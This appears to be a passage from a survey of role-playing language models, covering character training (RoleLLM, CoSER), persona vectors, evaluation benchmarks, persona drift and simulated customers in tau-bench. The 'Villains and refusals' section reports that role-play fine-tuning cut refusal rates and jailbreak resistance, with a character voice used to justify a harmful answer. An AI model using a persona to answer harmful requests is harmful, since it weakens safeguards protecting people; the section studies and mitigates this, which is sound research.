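Another approach is to train a smaller model on a stronger model's imitations of a character. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) chose 95 English and 5 Chinese characters from scripts. GPT-4 wrote a description and catchphrases for each, then answered ordinary requests in the character's voice. The prompt for each answer included the five most relevant exchanges from the script, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation. In one example, a user asks Hannibal Lecter for the length of a list of three fruits, and he gives the number and compliments the selection.

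These answers make up 147,609 of the 168,093 training and test samples. The other 20,484 teach facts about the characters. To create these samples, GPT-3.5 wrote question-and-answer pairs from parts of each profile and gave each pair a confidence score. A program then removed the low-scoring pairs.

Wang, Peng and colleagues trained a single LLaMA 7B model on many English roles at once, with the role named in the system message. They held ten roles out of the training data to test the model on new characters, and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with reference answers. On these ten roles, the model scored 41.3 for speaking style, while the best of the other open models scored 28.7. It scored 25.7 for knowledge of the roles, about the same as the original LLaMA. A model can therefore adopt a new character's speaking style from a short description, but it needs another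 source for facts about the character.

For familiar roles, the question-and-answer pairs raised the knowledge score from 21.4 to 38.1. Using retrieved script dialogue in place of the pairs lowered the score to 19.1, perhaps because irrelevant lines distracted such a small model. However, GPT models wrote both the training answers and the references for style and knowledge, so the overlap scores partly measure how much a model writes like GPT. Annotators judged that 77% of a sample of the answers correctly captured the character's style, personality and knowledge.

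Training LLaMA directly on the script dialogue lowered its average score from 16.9 to 8.1. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the scripts.

### Dialogue from novels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, also trained on original dialogue, but they added descriptions of the scene and the characters' motivations to each conversation. They obtained 771 of the top 1,000 books on a Goodreads list and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract 29,798 conversations, with an average of 13 turns. The dataset covers 17,966 characters. The messages contain speech from the books, along with thoughts and actions, some of which Claude inferred from context.

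The training method is called given-circumstance acting, a term from the theater director Konstantin Stanislavski. The model receives the scene, a character's profile and motivation, and the conversation. It learns to produce only that character's messages, so a conversation among four characters yields four training examples. Some examples omit the motivations, thoughts or other characters' profiles to prepare the model for shorter prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues also added Tulu 3 data to preserve the model's general abilities.

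Two sizes of Llama 3.1 were trained to play characters and tested in two ways. For the acting score, a model played every character in a scene and GPT-4o marked the flaws. In the second test, LifeChoice, the model had to identify which decision a character in a novel made.

| Model | Acting score (out of 100) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 61.1% |
| CoSER 8B, trained without thoughts | 54.3 | 59.9% |
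| CoSER 8B | 56.5 | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5 | 86.5% |
| CoSER 70B, trained without thoughts | 56.0 | 93.2% |
| CoSER 70B | 59.1 | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 76.0% |

CoSER 70B came close to GPT-4o at acting and scored 17.5 points higher on LifeChoice, which tests whether a model can predict characters' decisions. Its training books may include some of the novels used in LifeChoice, which would give it an advantage. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), human raters also ranked CoSER 70B first.

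*ACTOR* (2026) reproduces a scene in which two characters are supposed to discuss a model of a dome. When an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model plays them, one addresses himself by name, and both describe nearly the same handshake. With CoSER 8B, a character asks about the dome's shape, although the talk soon turns to general reassurance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that training on authentic dialogue is what makes a model better at playing characters. Their evidence is that Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a role-playing model trained on synthetic dialogue, scored 54.7, slightly below Llama 3.1 70B. But the gap is small compared with the variation between runs, and Higgs was built on the older Llama 3. A fair test would be to train one copy of the same model on authentic dialogue and another on synthetic dialogue.

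Being good at playing literary characters also doesn't make a model good at representing a population. In the study of persona collapse by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, the personas played by CoSER's smaller model had the most tightly clustered personalities.

### Synthetic characters

Novels include few everyday characters, such as plumbers, but *OpenCharacter* (2025) aims to train a model that can play any character a user describes. The paper expands personas from Persona Hub into 20,000 character profiles and pairs them with ordinary requests. It tries two ways of producing the replies: rewriting an existing answer in the character's voice, and writing a new answer from the profile.

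The dataset in the *OpenCharacter* paper has 306,000 dialogue pairs. After supervised fine-tuning on this kind of data, Llama 3 8B scored 4.52 out of 5 on PersonaGym, a benchmark for playing assigned personas. The paper describes this result as comparable to GPT-4o. Meta's chat version of the model scored 4.45 with prompting alone, so a builder with a clear written persona may gain little from this training.

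### Reasoning in character

The CoSER results suggest that a character's thoughts are useful training data. Without them, CoSER 8B made slightly fewer correct decisions than the original Llama. The larger model's decisions barely changed, but its acting score fell by three points.

A model that reasons before it replies may reason as an assistant and work out how the character should sound. *Thinking in Character* (2025) has the model think as the character instead. The plumber would think about the family with no hot water rather than about how an annoyed plumber talks. The prompt specifies what the thoughts should focus on, such as personal values or past experiences, and what language they should use. It also matches their depth to the scene, with a quick association for a joke and more analysis for a serious situation.

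Work from 2026 uses reinforcement learning to train models to play characters. The motivation, given in *CRPO* (2026), is that models that copy only a character's surface style tend to drift and contradict themselves. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards the character's reasoning based on checks that a program can run. It also adjusts the rewards using statistics for groups of roles, presumably because some roles are easier to score well on.

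*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces a reinforcement learning method that gives more weight to tokens that depend on the character's profile. Standard reinforcement learning gives every token in a reply the same credit, so a phrase that anyone might use counts as much as one that only this character would. The new method sets each token's weight by measuring how much the profile changes the model's uncertainty about it. In the plumber's complaint, "nine years" would probably get more weight than "I've bought".

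### Teaching a character not to know

A model trained on Beethoven's life still contains everything else it learned in pre-training. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by adding fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character. In each scene, someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know, and the character reacts with confusion.

Three models playing Beethoven were asked how to write a sorting program in Python. The one trained without protective scenes tried to answer, while the one trained with them said it didn't understand and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT, which was only prompted to play him, denied knowing Python but then compared sorting algorithms to arranging notes, which showed that it understood the question.

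Shao and colleagues describe this as teaching the model to forget, but they also say the model learns to pretend. The method doesn't remove the knowledge, so a persistent user might still get the model to reveal it.

Too many scenes of this kind could also make a character claim not to know things it should know. *RoleMRC* (2025) has 37,900 training instructions, including questions about a written passage that the character should answer, refuse or attempt, depending on whether the passage contains the answer and whether the role has the ability to give it. Training data for the plumber would similarly need questions about water heaters that he answers and questions about consumer law that he can't.

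### How training shifts a model's character

Role-play training changes the same weights that the model uses in its other conversations. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) offers a way to measure the effect. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice or flattery, and then to avoid it. They record the model's activations during its replies and subtract one average from the other:

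*v* = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Adding or subtracting a multiple of *v* in the activations strengthens or weakens the trait in the model's behavior. Developers can also use the vector to detect side effects of fine-tuning, because changes in a model's behavior correlated with shifts along this direction. Some of these shifts occurred after training on data that contained only mistakes, such as bad medical advice. One remedy is to add the vector during training, so that the weights change less in that direction.

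Lu and colleagues applied a related method to the Assistant persona. They limited how far the models' activations could move from the Assistant's usual range, which made the models less likely to take on harmful characters.

Developers can also train the Assistant's own character. *Open Character Training* (2025) does this for 11 personas in three open-weight models, using written principles and conversations in which the model reflects on itself. The resulting characters were more robust than those made by prompting or by adjusting activations. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a similar method changed the model's apparent beliefs more than ordinary fine-tuning did, so making a character more robust may also change more of the model.

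### Villains and refusals

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured how role-play training affects safety. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on RoleLLM's data for each of 95 characters, then sent each copy harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 98% to 75%. In one example, the model used the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to justify a harmful answer.

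Models trained to play villains were among the least likely to refuse harmful requests. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 24% of them, and the one trained as Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* refused 45%, compared with 89% for the one trained as Stephen Hawking.

The character can't explain the whole decline, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. Wang, Peng and colleagues had removed refusals from the RoleLLM data to keep the characters in role. A model that trains on thousands of answers and no refusals may learn to refuse less, whichever character it plays. The large differences between characters are better evidence that the role contributes to the decline.

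Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called SaRFT, which looks for risky examples in each character's training data. It compares how probable an answer is with no prompt, with the character's profile, and with the profile plus instructions to be unsafe. If an answer is twice as probable with the profile than with no prompt, but three times as probable with the unsafe instructions added, SaRFT flags it because it fits the unsafe prompt better than the role. The model still trains on flagged examples, but a penalty keeps its behavior on them close to the original model's.

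The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models refused, averaged over ten roles and three sets of requests.

| Base model | Before training | Ordinary role-play training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in each model, with almost the same role-play scores as ordinary training. Fine-tuning improved resistance to jailbreaks in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama, although Zhao and colleagues report that resistance improved. Llama's refusal rate under attack fell from 79% to 46% with ordinary training and to 62% with SaRFT.

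The trained models were still speaking in role during these tests, so the results don't show whether playing Freddy Krueger makes a model more harmful as an ordinary assistant. The work on persona vectors shows that bad examples can change a model's default behavior, but a novel with a villain is a different kind of example. The CoSER benchmarks don't settle the question for fiction either, because they measure acting. If training selects a character, as Marks and colleagues believe, naming the role in every training example should help the model attribute cruel lines to the villain instead of the Assistant.

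A role can also make a model safer. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on a deliberately safe role so that it resists jailbreaks.

### Models that are too nice to play villains

Safety training can also weaken a performance. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested models on characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and found that portrayals became less convincing as characters became less moral. Models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, often replacing scheming with open aggression.

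Wang, Wang and colleagues saw a similar loss of subtlety in their scenes with Cersei Lannister, the queen in *Game of Thrones*. CoSER 70B reproduced her suppressed anger, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made her only arrogant and proud. The supplier could have the same trouble simulating a caller who lies about a damaged part, because an agent that just shouts gives staff no practice at spotting the lie.

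Training a model to play dishonest characters could improve its performance but lower its refusal rate. A supplier that only needs the model to play a caller who is dishonest about a water heater can train it on that behavior and keep examples in which the caller refuses requests for dangerous information.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, the best-known consumer service for role-play, lets people create and talk to their own characters. It had more than 25 million monthly users in 2025, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. Several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, as CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes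 a court filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes.

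## Grading how well a model plays its role

Builders who prompt or train a model to play a character need to check the result. A performance has several parts, and one reply can get some right and others wrong. Suppose a trainee tells the supplier's simulated plumber that his water heater can't arrive before Monday, and he answers:

> Monday's no good to me. I've bought from you people for nine years. Fine, keep the order, but I want the 10% your refund rules give me for a late delivery.

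According to his persona, he cancels unless the supplier can deliver the next day, and he doesn't know its refund rules.

| Part of the performance | Question for the grader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does he know what the character knows, and no more? | Fail: he cites rules he has never seen |
| Style | Does he talk like the character? | Pass: short, blunt sentences |
| Personality | Does he have the right temperament? | Pass: loyal but out of patience |
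| Decisions | Does he do what the character would do? | Fail: he keeps the order |
| Staying in role | Does he remain the customer? | Pass |
| Being good company | Would people enjoy talking to him? | Pass for a game, but irrelevant to staff training |

A single overall score would hide this pattern. It would also be a poor measure of how well an agent does a job. Ji and colleagues scored job performance separately when they gave models professional roles.

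### Scoring one reply at a time

*CharacterEval* (2024) is a Chinese benchmark with 1,785 conversations involving 77 characters from novels and scripts. The model continues a conversation as the character, and CharacterRM, a model trained for this purpose, scores the reply. *CPO* (2025), which used the benchmark's 4,564 test examples, lists twelve measures in three groups:

- Conversational ability covers fluency, coherence and consistency.
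- Character consistency covers how much the reply reveals of the character's knowledge, whether that knowledge is accurate or invented, and whether behavior and speech fit the character.
- Attractiveness covers human-likeness, communication skills, variety of expression and empathy.

One reply can't display all of a character's traits. For example, a grader can't judge the plumber's memory from "Cancel it, then." *CharacterBench* therefore separates traits that should appear in every reply, such as morality and believability, from those that appear only when the conversation calls for them, such as memory and knowledge, and it uses questions designed to bring out the second kind. According to *Character-R1*, *CharacterBench* has 22,859 human-annotated samples covering 3,956 characters and 11 measures. In June 2026, *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and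 Role-Aware Policy Optimization* tested its training method on both benchmarks.

### Interviewing the character

*InCharacter* (2024) tests an agent's personality by interviewing it in character. The method turns the items of a psychological scale into open questions, derives trait scores from the answers, and compares the scores with how people see the character. In their survey, Wang and colleagues credit this work with introducing "personality fidelity" as something to evaluate.

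Suppose people rate a character's extraversion at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and an interview with the agent gives a score of 3.8. The gap is 1 point out of a possible 4, so the error is 0.25. Averaging the errors for all the traits gives one figure for the character. But two characters can have the same traits and differ in other ways, so a low error doesn't show that the agent knows the character's history or would make the same choices.

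A fixed set of traits also describes some characters poorly. Scrooge is a miser at the start of *A Christmas Carol* and generous at the end, so the right answer to a question about him depends on the chapter. *ArcANE* (2026) tests this with 4,854 questions about particular phases of 570 character arcs. Models did best when the prompt included an account of the character's arc. Retrieving passages from the book was not enough for situations the book doesn't contain. The benchmark compares each answer with one reading of the character, though other readings may be equally defensible.

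### Placing the persona in a situation

*PersonaGym* chooses settings that suit a persona and generates questions for those settings. Its five tasks test what the agent would do, how it justifies an action, how it talks, whether it stays consistent with the persona and whether it avoids toxic replies. The PersonaScore is the average of the five task scores.

Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several models in *PersonaArena*. GPT-4.1 scored 4.28 out of 5 and Qwen3-8B scored 3.66. Both scored about 4.9 for avoiding toxic replies, and excluding that task widens the gap between them from 0.62 to 0.78. Scores from different studies aren't comparable. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B in *OpenCharacter* scored higher than GPT-4.1 did here, but it played different personas.

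Shi and colleagues object that questions and answers are unlike real conversation, in which a personality comes out gradually. Their own benchmark puts the persona in a scene:

1. An "environment agent" writes a scene for one of 1,000 personas based on real people's blog posts. In one scene, a 23-year-old dancer named Kendall is at the barber's with a friend, unsure whether to cut off the long hair she used to be proud of.
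2. The model under test plays Kendall. Qwen3-32B plays the friend and the barber, and also runs the scene.
3. After each round, the environment agent checks whether Kendall has revealed her background, personality, values, interests and experiences. The scene ends when most of these are clear or new rounds add little.
4. Three model judges score the scene on eight measures, such as accurate knowledge, emotional expression and adaptability. If they disagree strongly, each submits its reasons and evidence, and GPT-4o mini decides.

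GPT-5.1 averaged 3.96 out of 5, GPT-4.1 3.95, DeepSeek-V3.2 3.90 and Llama 3.1 8B 3.33. The top two are effectively tied, since GPT-4.1's average typically varied by 0.14 between runs. Each run used only ten personas, and two-thirds of the personas in the full set are aged 25 to 34.

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) has agents complete tasks in surveys, chats, websites and desktop apps, whereas an agent in a written scene only describes its actions. A program checks what the agents did. The tasks don't mention the trait under test, so an agent playing a thrifty persona, for example, would have to choose the cheaper plan without a reminder to save money.

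### Covering the whole profile

A long conversation can still leave much of a persona untested. *TRACE Bench* (2026), from the GameMind Lab at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, therefore turns each profile into a checklist before the conversation starts. One character, Mateo Vilar, is an accounting director at the port of Barcelona whose cousin wants him to release a shipment and sort out the tax later. The checklist requires him to notice small errors in the accounts and to keep family out of business. A simulated user plays the cousin, slips in a wrong figure and appeals to family loyalty. This simulated user also privately marks each item as passed or failed and records the lines that support its verdict. One violation fails an item, even if the model behaves correctly later.

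The Kuaishou team also applied its method to 95 published conversations from another benchmark, in which the user followed no checklist. After 102 messages each, these conversations had tested only 74% of 1,112 checklist items and revealed 24 failures. With the same model in the same roles, a user following the checklist tested 99.9% of the items within 65 messages and revealed 185 failures. One of the published conversations had an average judge score of 99.5 but tested only five of nine items. It turned to old photographs and never reached the character's mafia secrets. A user following a checklist will cover more of it, but the extra failures show that free conversation also missed real mistakes.

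*TRACE Bench* has current scores for 26 models, each tested on the same 200 cases. The table shows eight of these models. For the last column, the simulated user tested the same requirements with tactics that had exposed failures in the first round.

| Model | Overall score | Role requirements met | Requirements met under harder questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.0 | 95.5% | 90.7% |
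| GPT-5.5 | 95.3 | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| GLM-5 | 92.3 | 93.9% | 91.1% |
| M2-HER (role-play) | 91.0 | 87.8% | 80.3% |
| CoSER 70B (role-play) | 86.0 | 83.2% | 74.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 78.6 | 87.8% | 80.6% |
| CoSER 8B (role-play) | 64.5 | 53.5% | 45.2% |

The test has no clear winner because the best models score similarly and their order changes with the questioning. Most models trained for role-play rank below the leading general models, though some, such as CoSER, are built on older models.

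The overall score is weighted 45% for role requirements, 25% for language quality, 15% for suitable length, 10% for variety and 5% for memory. M2-HER and Ministral 3 14B met the same share of their role requirements, but their overall scores differ by more than 12 points, mainly because of language quality and length. The separate scores are therefore more useful to a builder. Even those assess one character at a time, and M2-HER scores well here although it covered the human range poorly in the study of persona collapse.

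The checklist method is weaker at measuring charm, pacing and emotional nuance. A character can meet every requirement and still be dull, so a companion or game character also needs ratings from the people who will talk to it.

### Measuring role drift

Role drift is the gradual loss of a persona over a long conversation. In 2024, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) identifies the model as LLaMA-2-70B, which was talking to a copy of itself. One suspected cause is that the persona appears only at the start and has less influence as the conversation grows. A 200-word persona is half of the text after 200 words of conversation, but about 1% after 20,000.

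To measure drift, a tester can ask the agent the same questions at several points. *SPASM* (2026) asks about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivation, converts each answer into an embedding and compares it with the first answer:

drift at turn *t* = 1 − similarity(answer at turn *t*, first answer)

Identical answers give a drift of 0. The area under a plot of drift over time gives a total for the conversation. But people's feelings also change for good reasons. If the supplier finds a heater for the plumber, the plumber's relief will count as drift in emotion, so a tester should also read the answers.

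Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including Gaston and HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, the user asked the characters about themselves, and in the other half the user wanted help with tasks such as recipes and travel plans. To avoid the expense of generating a new long conversation for every test question, the researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from the beginning to the end, and asked the same questions after each cut. The questions included an interview like *InCharacter*'s, so the researchers could track personality over time.

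The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined, especially when the user wanted help with tasks. Their personality traits moved away from the reference values and toward those of the same model without a persona. Each model could read its conversations in full, so the decline was not caused by the opening instructions being cut off.

Some other scores improved as the models drifted out of character. In conversations about the characters, answers to general requests became about as good as those from a model without a persona. The models also refused more of the harmful requests. A developer who tracked only helpfulness and safety could mistake this drift for progress.

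A model can also drift away from the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues tracked models' internal activations and found that the models drifted most in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable when coding. Together, the two studies suggest that practical tasks pull a model toward the Assistant, whether or not it started with another persona.

### Training a character to stay consistent

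Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play patients, students and chat partners. One problem they wanted to fix was simulated patients with depression who became cheerful after a single exchange. A model judge measured consistency in three ways:

- Consistency with the persona is the share of the agent's lines that fit its prompt.
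- Consistency with earlier lines is the share of lines that contradict nothing the agent has already said. A conflict with even one earlier line counts as a failure.
- Consistency of beliefs is the share of questions about the persona that have the same answer in the conversation so far as in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning with these scores as rewards reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. For example, if 20 lines in 100 had conflicted with the persona, a 55% reduction would leave 9.

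Abdulhai and colleagues checked all three measures against human ratings. However, a model judge provided both the rewards and the final scores, so the models may partly have learned what that judge accepts. A high consistency score also doesn't guarantee realism, since a simulated patient who never responds to good treatment could get a perfect score.

### Can the judges be trusted?

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges can tell which character is speaking. They argue that a judge without this ability can't reliably assess a performance. Each question gives two lines of dialogue and names the first speaker. The judge then chooses who said the second line from four or five candidates with written profiles. The 28,565 questions come from English novels, Chinese scripts, and videos of experts explaining a subject to people ranging from children to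 fellow experts.

In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him. The reply addresses Harry by name and says he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Readers can work out that Ron is speaking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Hermione because the reply sounded measured and logical.

The best model, an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 68.8% of speakers, compared with 58.2% for GPT-4.1 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. Twenty volunteers, all undergraduates or doctoral students, averaged 90.8%, but they answered only 50 questions, all chosen because another model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got them wrong. The models were scored on the full set, from which Zhou and colleagues had already removed questions that were easy for an earlier Qwen model. The 22-point gap between the volunteers and the best model is therefore based on different sets of questions, and it doesn't show how either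 group would do on ordinary dialogue.

The task also differs from normal grading, where the judge knows which character is speaking and has to decide whether the line suits them. The study is better evidence that judges can overlook obvious clues and rely too much on style. Reasoning seems to help. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for the similar Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning on role-play data lowered the scores of the two models tested.

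An August 2026 paper, also called *PersonaEval* (2026), has nothing to do with this test. It describes simulated users for trying out applications.

Some newer model judges agree well with people. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-played answers had correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, close to the annotators' correlation of 0.88 with each other.

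A judge's high agreement with people can mean less when most items pass. The simulated user in *TRACE Bench* matched the majority verdict of seven human annotators on 93% of 600 checklist items. But models pass about 85% of items on average, so a judge that passed everything might agree with people about 85% of the time.

A single judge can agree with human ratings about as well as a panel does. In *PersonaArena*, the panel's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.67 for Qwen3-32B alone and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 alone. Qwen3-32B agreed with people better than the panel did on four of the eight measures, although Shi and colleagues write that the panel did better on all of them. Qwen3-32B was also one of the models under test, and it played the supporting characters. In a small comparison of judges, it rated its own scenes slightly above GPT-4.1's (3.92 to 3.88), while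 GPT-4o rated GPT-4.1's higher (4.17 to 3.88).

Judges can also credit a model with text it didn't write. An early version of *TRACE Bench* began each conversation with a prepared opening that included lines for the character. In 45% of conversations, the simulated user cited that opening as evidence for at least one verdict in the first round. The final version has no prepared opening.

### Choosing measures that fit the purpose

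In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed in detail 122 of the 1,676 papers they found on language-model agents from 2021 to 2024. They describe researchers' choice of measures as inconsistent and often arbitrary. Their guideline is to first choose measures that suit what the agent has been given, such as a personality or a work history, and then measures that suit its task. For example, an agent with a history should be tested for consistency with that history, and a simulation of public opinion should be compared with real opinion and checked for bias.

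The village of Smallville is their example of a good match. The researchers who built it interviewed the agents about their memories and plans. They also tracked how news and relationships spread, because the village was meant to work as a society too. The number of agents who knew that one of them was running for mayor rose from one to eight.

Their example of a poor match is a conference submission in which agents with personalities and relationships had to plan routes and run election campaigns. The evaluation measured arrival rates, travel time and campaign strategy, but not whether the agents behaved like the people described.

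For each purpose, the guideline recommends the three kinds of measure that earlier papers used most. Chen and colleagues present it as a starting point, and a popular measure can still be a bad one. For the supplier's training calls, the plumber's decisions and his ability to stay in role matter most. A game studio using the same character would care more about his voice and whether players enjoy his company.

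### A checklist for a sound evaluation

- The measures fit the agent's purpose, and the results list them separately as well as in any total.
- The conversation gives the agent a reason to show each trait, and the evidence comes from its own words or actions.
- The test lasts as long as real use and includes the tasks that users will bring.
- The same model without a persona provides a baseline, and repeated runs show how much the scores vary by chance.
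- People grade a sample, and the study reports their agreement with the judge, with each other and with a judge that passes everything.
- The judge has not supplied the training rewards, played a part in the scene or graded its own performance.
- If the agent stands in for real people, the study compares its behavior with theirs.

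## Setting up a simulated user to test an assistant

The supplier created its simulated plumber to train staff, but the same agent can also call the supplier's chatbot to test it. A fixed list of questions wouldn't be enough, because the customer's next message depends on whether the chatbot asks for an order number, offers a later date or misunderstands the request. Replaying a recorded call stops making sense as soon as the chatbot's reply differs from the original. People could play the customer, but hiring them for hundreds of calls after every change to the chatbot would be slow and expensive.

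The customer also makes the job harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on fixing faults on a simulated phone. When the models had to guide a simulated customer instead of operating the phone themselves, their success rates fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini.

### How τ-bench works

The standard design comes from *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online store and 50 for an airline.

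In one store task, a language model plays Mei Davis, following an instruction that the agent can't see. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages short.

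The agent has the store's policy and 15 tools, most of them for looking up or changing records. Mei sees only the agent's messages, not its tool calls. The policy allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose between returning the bottle, which saves $54.04, and the exchange, which saves $41.64. The conversation ends when Mei writes a stop marker or the agent has taken 30 actions.

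A program then scores the result:

score = (final database is correct) × (agent gave the required information)

Each part is scored 0 or 1. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else and mention both amounts. Any conversation that leads to that result passes, so an agent would pass even if it broke the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

This check works only if each task has one correct outcome. If Mei's instruction didn't specify how she wants her refund, she might choose differently each time. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran every store task more than 40 times and examined those that agents rarely solved. Still, 4 of the 40 GPT-4o failures they reviewed came from errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction.

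### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = (ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) / (ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials)

Suppose the chatbot handles the plumber's call correctly in 6 of 8 trials. For *k* = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four successful trials and 70 ways to choose any four, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. The average success rate is 75%. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, a common measure for coding models, is 100% because only two trials failed.

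The benchmark's score is the average of pass^k over all tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of store tasks on average, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). The agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, and a company would want to know which tasks it could handle dependably.

### Successors in use in 2026

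In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can act as well as talk. In the telecom tasks, the customer has a phone with 30 functions, such as checking the signal or turning off airplane mode, and a program checks whether the phone works at the end.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and spoken calls with background noise and customers who interrupt. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the banking tasks at launch. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% of the spoken tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions.

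*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests whether a model can build a service agent. It gives the model a business's records, a simulated client to question and a budget, then tests the finished agent on simulated customers. Agents built by the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of these tests, compared with 82.2% for agents designed by experts.

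Other researchers have extended the original design. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-Trait, which gives customers personas and adds telecom and telehealth tasks, and *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an agent across many service domains. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translates three domains into Japanese and repairs faulty tasks. On this version, Claude Fable 5 solved 91% of airline tasks, 85% of store tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, so the older domains leave little room to separate the best models.

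Scores from different reports are hard to compare because the tasks and scoring have changed. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test lists faults in 24 of its 50 tasks. Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and store tasks in a later version were invalid. They also found that the scoring program left out trials in which the agent kept sending empty or malformed replies. Counting these as failures lowered the airline score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 93.3% to 28.7%.

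The model that plays the customer varies too. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, *MAD-OPD* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, and Yano and colleagues used GLM-5.2. This choice matters because the simulated customer can cause a trial to fail. In the Japanese store tasks, the agent built on GLM-5.2 failed 63 trials, and a model judge attributed 36 of those failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent.

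### Designing the customer

The builder first has to decide what the simulated user knows. Instructions in τ²-bench list known and unknown information separately. One store customer knows his order number but not whether the order has shipped, and has forgotten his email address. *FloCA* (2026) has a model go through real dialogues and keep only what the user could know, such as their goal, what they can observe and what they have already tried. To prevent leaks, the simulated client's prompt in τ^τ-bench contains only the facts the client may discuss. A program can then count how many of those facts the developer uncovered.

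The next decision is when the simulated customer reveals each fact. If the customer gives everything in the first message, the test can't show whether the agent asks the right questions. Barres and colleagues tell their simulated customer to wait for the agent to ask, and to paraphrase its instructions rather than recite them.

Simulated customers also need a rule for responding to the agent's mistakes. In the telecom tasks, they follow advice that doesn't work but show mild frustration after the first failure. Mistakes the customer might miss are harder to handle. In one τ-bench conversation, the customer accepted the wrong lamp because it didn't check the features of the one the agent recommended. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers do this too. A simulated customer that catches every error gives the agent help that a real one might not give, so the instruction should specify what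 this customer would notice.

The stopping rule works best when it names something the simulated customer can observe, such as signal bars on the phone. Barres and colleagues use separate markers for a finished task, a transfer to another agent and a situation the instruction doesn't cover. With the last marker, the customer doesn't have to invent an answer. Without a clear rule, simulated users can settle for too little help. *KnowSim* (2026) reports that simulated users given a plain prompt on math problems declared themselves satisfied and stopped after 3.1 turns, while people continued for 8.6.

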